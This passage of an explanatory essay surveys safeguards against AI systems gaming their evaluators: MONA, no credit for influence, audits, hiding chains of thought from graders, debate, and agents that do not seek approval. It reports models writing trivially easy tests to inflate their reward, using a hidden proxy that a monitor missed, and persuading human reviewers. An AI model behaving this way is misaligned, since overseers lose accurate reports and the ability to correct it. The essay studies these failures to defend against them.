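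Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. When the researchers applied the same rewards one step at a time, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on the held-back tests.

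In another task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched that answer only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost nothing objectionable in its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

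Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible, regardless of how things turned out. When the researchers based it on simulated outcomes instead, the gaming came back. Other researchers have proposed showing people simulated outcomes to cure sycophancy, but this remedy for flattery in a single answer could bring back gaming over several steps.

MONA gives the two-phenomena view little support, since it works the same way whether the later reward comes from software or a person. It also leaves the system with a reason to make the approver think well of its current action, which is the case that most concerns an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues' own analysis shows this, and they say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy. MONA may rule out good actions that an overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder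 to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

### No credit for influence

An earlier paper, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), directly addresses the incentive to influence people. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to harm on purpose and its ideal state is hard to specify, as with a person's political beliefs. The paper proposes training the agent on a reward that leaves out whatever the agent gained by changing those beliefs, so designers don't have to specify which beliefs are good.

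In the simplest illustration, an agent is heading for an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way, and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and collects 10. The altered agent calculates its reward as though he will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. The altered agent can therefore respond to changes in the delicate state, here the person's position, but has no incentive to cause them.

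The same idea applies to V = J(e, s). An applicant would earn J(e, s₀), where s₀ is the state of mind the committee member would have been in if the applicant had behaved in some default way. If flattery raises her verdict from 4 to 9, he still gets credit for 4. But he gets the full 9 if an invented pilot study raises it that far, because the study changes the evidence, e. The designer could go further and treat the member's beliefs about the project as delicate, but then an applicant would also get no credit for pointing out the control experiment she had missed.

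Designers have to work out s₀, which nobody observes. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify these effects, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. They suggest simulating a trusted policy, making an assumption about how the state would normally drift, or freezing the state at its starting value. Choosing among these options raises the yardstick problem again.

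They also tried the method on a simulated service that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever it shows them. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics repeatedly.

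Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. The persuasion experiments can't show whether people's judgment is stable, because the systems in them were trying to persuade. But they suggest that a system that gives long, detailed answers simply because users find them helpful might sway its reviewers by the number of claims it makes, even with no incentive to sway anyone.

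### Separate auditors

A developer can also have a different evaluator check the results without using its verdicts in training. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding task, held-back tests served this purpose and showed that the model with the higher measured reward wrote the worse code.

Audits work whether an AI is gaming a formula or a person, provided the auditor doesn't share the first evaluator's weaknesses. Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly approves 30% of bad outputs. Both will approve 9% if their mistakes are independent, but may approve as many as 30% if they fall for the same things. Since the AI out-persuaded people in almost every subgroup, adding a second reviewer who reads the same persuasive explanation probably leaves the joint rate closer to 30%. A second reviewer who looks at test results or training records instead, and never reads the explanation, catches more of the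 first reviewer's mistakes.

An audit can also become a target. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a system and releases the first one that passes. If every version is bad and each has an independent 10% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. Even if nobody tries to cheat or shows the system the audit, the developer is selecting on the audit's errors, as the committee did with its honest proposals.

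In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes the announcements, the assessors can receive training data, source code, partly trained versions of models and access to staff. Apollo will send a team of six for four months. It will assess, among other claims, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards, and it can investigate this partly from records the models didn't write.

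Human institutions can also limit an audit. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

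### Keeping reasoning out of the score

Some evidence stops being useful when people reward it. Many AI systems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. If the reward in training also depends on the reasoning, a system may learn to write reasoning that satisfies the grader and leaves out anything alarming. The reasoning would then look better but be less informative to developers, much as applicants' proposals became less informative once a committee gave them more weight.

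The obvious precaution is to hide the chain of thought from the graders, but this takes some care in practice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment of an OpenAI report, describes graders that saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. These graders were language models whose scores helped set the reward. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

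OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A record of what each grader could read would fit well in that documentation, since an outsider can't tell this from the finished model.

This precaution, like other forms of secrecy, applies to both human and automated graders. It protects a source of evidence about gaming, but it doesn't stop the system from gaming the answers that the graders still see.

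### Debate and other help for the judge

The usual proposal for helping an outmatched judge is debate. Two AI systems defend opposing answers in front of her, and each earns reward when she sides with it. Proponents hope that lying will lose, because the opponent will point out the lie, and the judge can often follow that explanation more easily than she could have found the lie herself.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out four claims a developer would have to defend before relying on debate. Training must have come close to a global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other strategy. At such an equilibrium, the system must err in only a small fraction of cases. That fraction must stay small during deployment, while training continues. The system must also be unable to cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate. With an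 error rate of 0.1%, a system that answers a million questions will get about 1,000 wrong. That may be acceptable if people can correct the answers later, but not if a single mistake would be disastrous.

The argument also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they see. The persuasion results give some reason to doubt this, because participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Debate deliberately trains two systems to persuade and relies on each to expose the other's false claims.

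A fair reply is that the participants had no opponent to help them. A person who misses a false claim alone may recognize it once someone explains the error. Equal length limits would also prevent either side from winning just by saying more. Developers would still have to test whether the judge then follows the better argument on the kinds of questions they care about.

Overseers can also get help that doesn't require an opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract every factual claim from a conversation and check it by searching the web. An overseer could use a similar system during a conversation. It would catch invented statistics, but not a persuader that selects only true facts that favour its case.

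Debate mainly helps when the evaluator being gamed is a person, because a person can respond to objections. It can also help indirectly when the evaluator is a metric, such as a count of each applicant's papers. The person who maintains the count might change the rule if a rival applicant showed her that someone had split one study into five papers.

### Agents that don't seek a good verdict

All these safeguards accept that the system is trying to get a favorable verdict from its overseers. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers shouldn't build agents with that aim.

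He asks us to imagine a mother who can choose what her child cares about. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. The child who cares about her evaluation has a reason to look for ways to mislead her, and the better he plans, the more ways he will find. The child who cares about working hard has no such reason. He might still misjudge some of his own plans, but he isn't searching for plans that he would misjudge.

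On this argument, a more reliable grader doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still looks for the grader's mistakes. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the agent. He also thought it wasteful to build a system in which one part works to fool another part that is meant to resist being fooled.

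Turner accepts that one could call this Goodharting, but he thinks the label obscures a difference between kinds of goals. Two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, have slightly different goals, but both will make diamonds. An agent that wants a high estimate of the number of diamonds may make none. Its goal is about somebody's opinion, so it isn't just a slightly inaccurate version of the goal of making diamonds. This objection to the "simply" in the one-phenomenon view applies equally to human and automated graders.

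One reply was that the argument is too broad, because a rubric that gives full marks to one exact sequence of actions and zero to everything else leaves nothing to exploit. Turner agreed, and limited his claim to plans that the designers couldn't have specified themselves, which are the plans people most want an AI's help with.

Another reply was that developers may have no alternative, because a system that has no human examples to copy and can't learn by playing against itself may have to search for plans that a learned evaluation rates highly. Critics of pessimism about graders have also questioned the assumption that the planner will become more capable than its supervisor, since a training change that makes one AI better at planning might be adapted to make another better at judging plans.

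Nobody can simply install the better motive, either. The mother would need some way to tell which child she has, and both work hard while she is watching. Developers who followed Turner's advice would still need audits to find out whether they had succeeded.

His proposal also addresses only part of the problem, because a system can mislead its judges without seeking their approval. He distinguishes an agent that seeks high ratings from one that ratings have shaped during training. The programming system in Wen and colleagues' study may not have been seeking approval, but its training had favoured programs that people wrongly approved.

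### The safeguards compared

Most of these safeguards apply to both kinds of gaming, but they leave different openings for a persuasive system.

| Safeguard | Against a gamed formula | Against a gamed person | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting optimization | Yes, if exploits are rare | Yes, if persuasive fakes are rare | A system that is persuasive by default |
| Limits on length and speed | Only if the formula rewards volume | Partly | Short arguments that still mislead |
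| Approving single steps (MONA) | Yes, for gaming that takes several steps | Yes, for influence that pays off later | Flattery or deception in a single step |
| No credit for influence | Yes, for tampering with the formula | Yes, for changing the evaluator | False evidence and accidental influence |
| Separate audits | Yes, if the auditor uses a different test | Yes, if the auditor doesn't share the weakness | Repeated selection on the audit |
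| Hiding reasoning from graders | Preserves evidence of gaming | Preserves evidence of gaming | Gaming of the answers themselves |
| Debate | Only through whoever maintains the formula | Possibly, if judges can follow rebuttals | Judges who reward the wrong side |
| Agents that don't seek a verdict | Yes, for deliberate gaming | Yes, for deliberate gaming | Errors that training rewards by accident |
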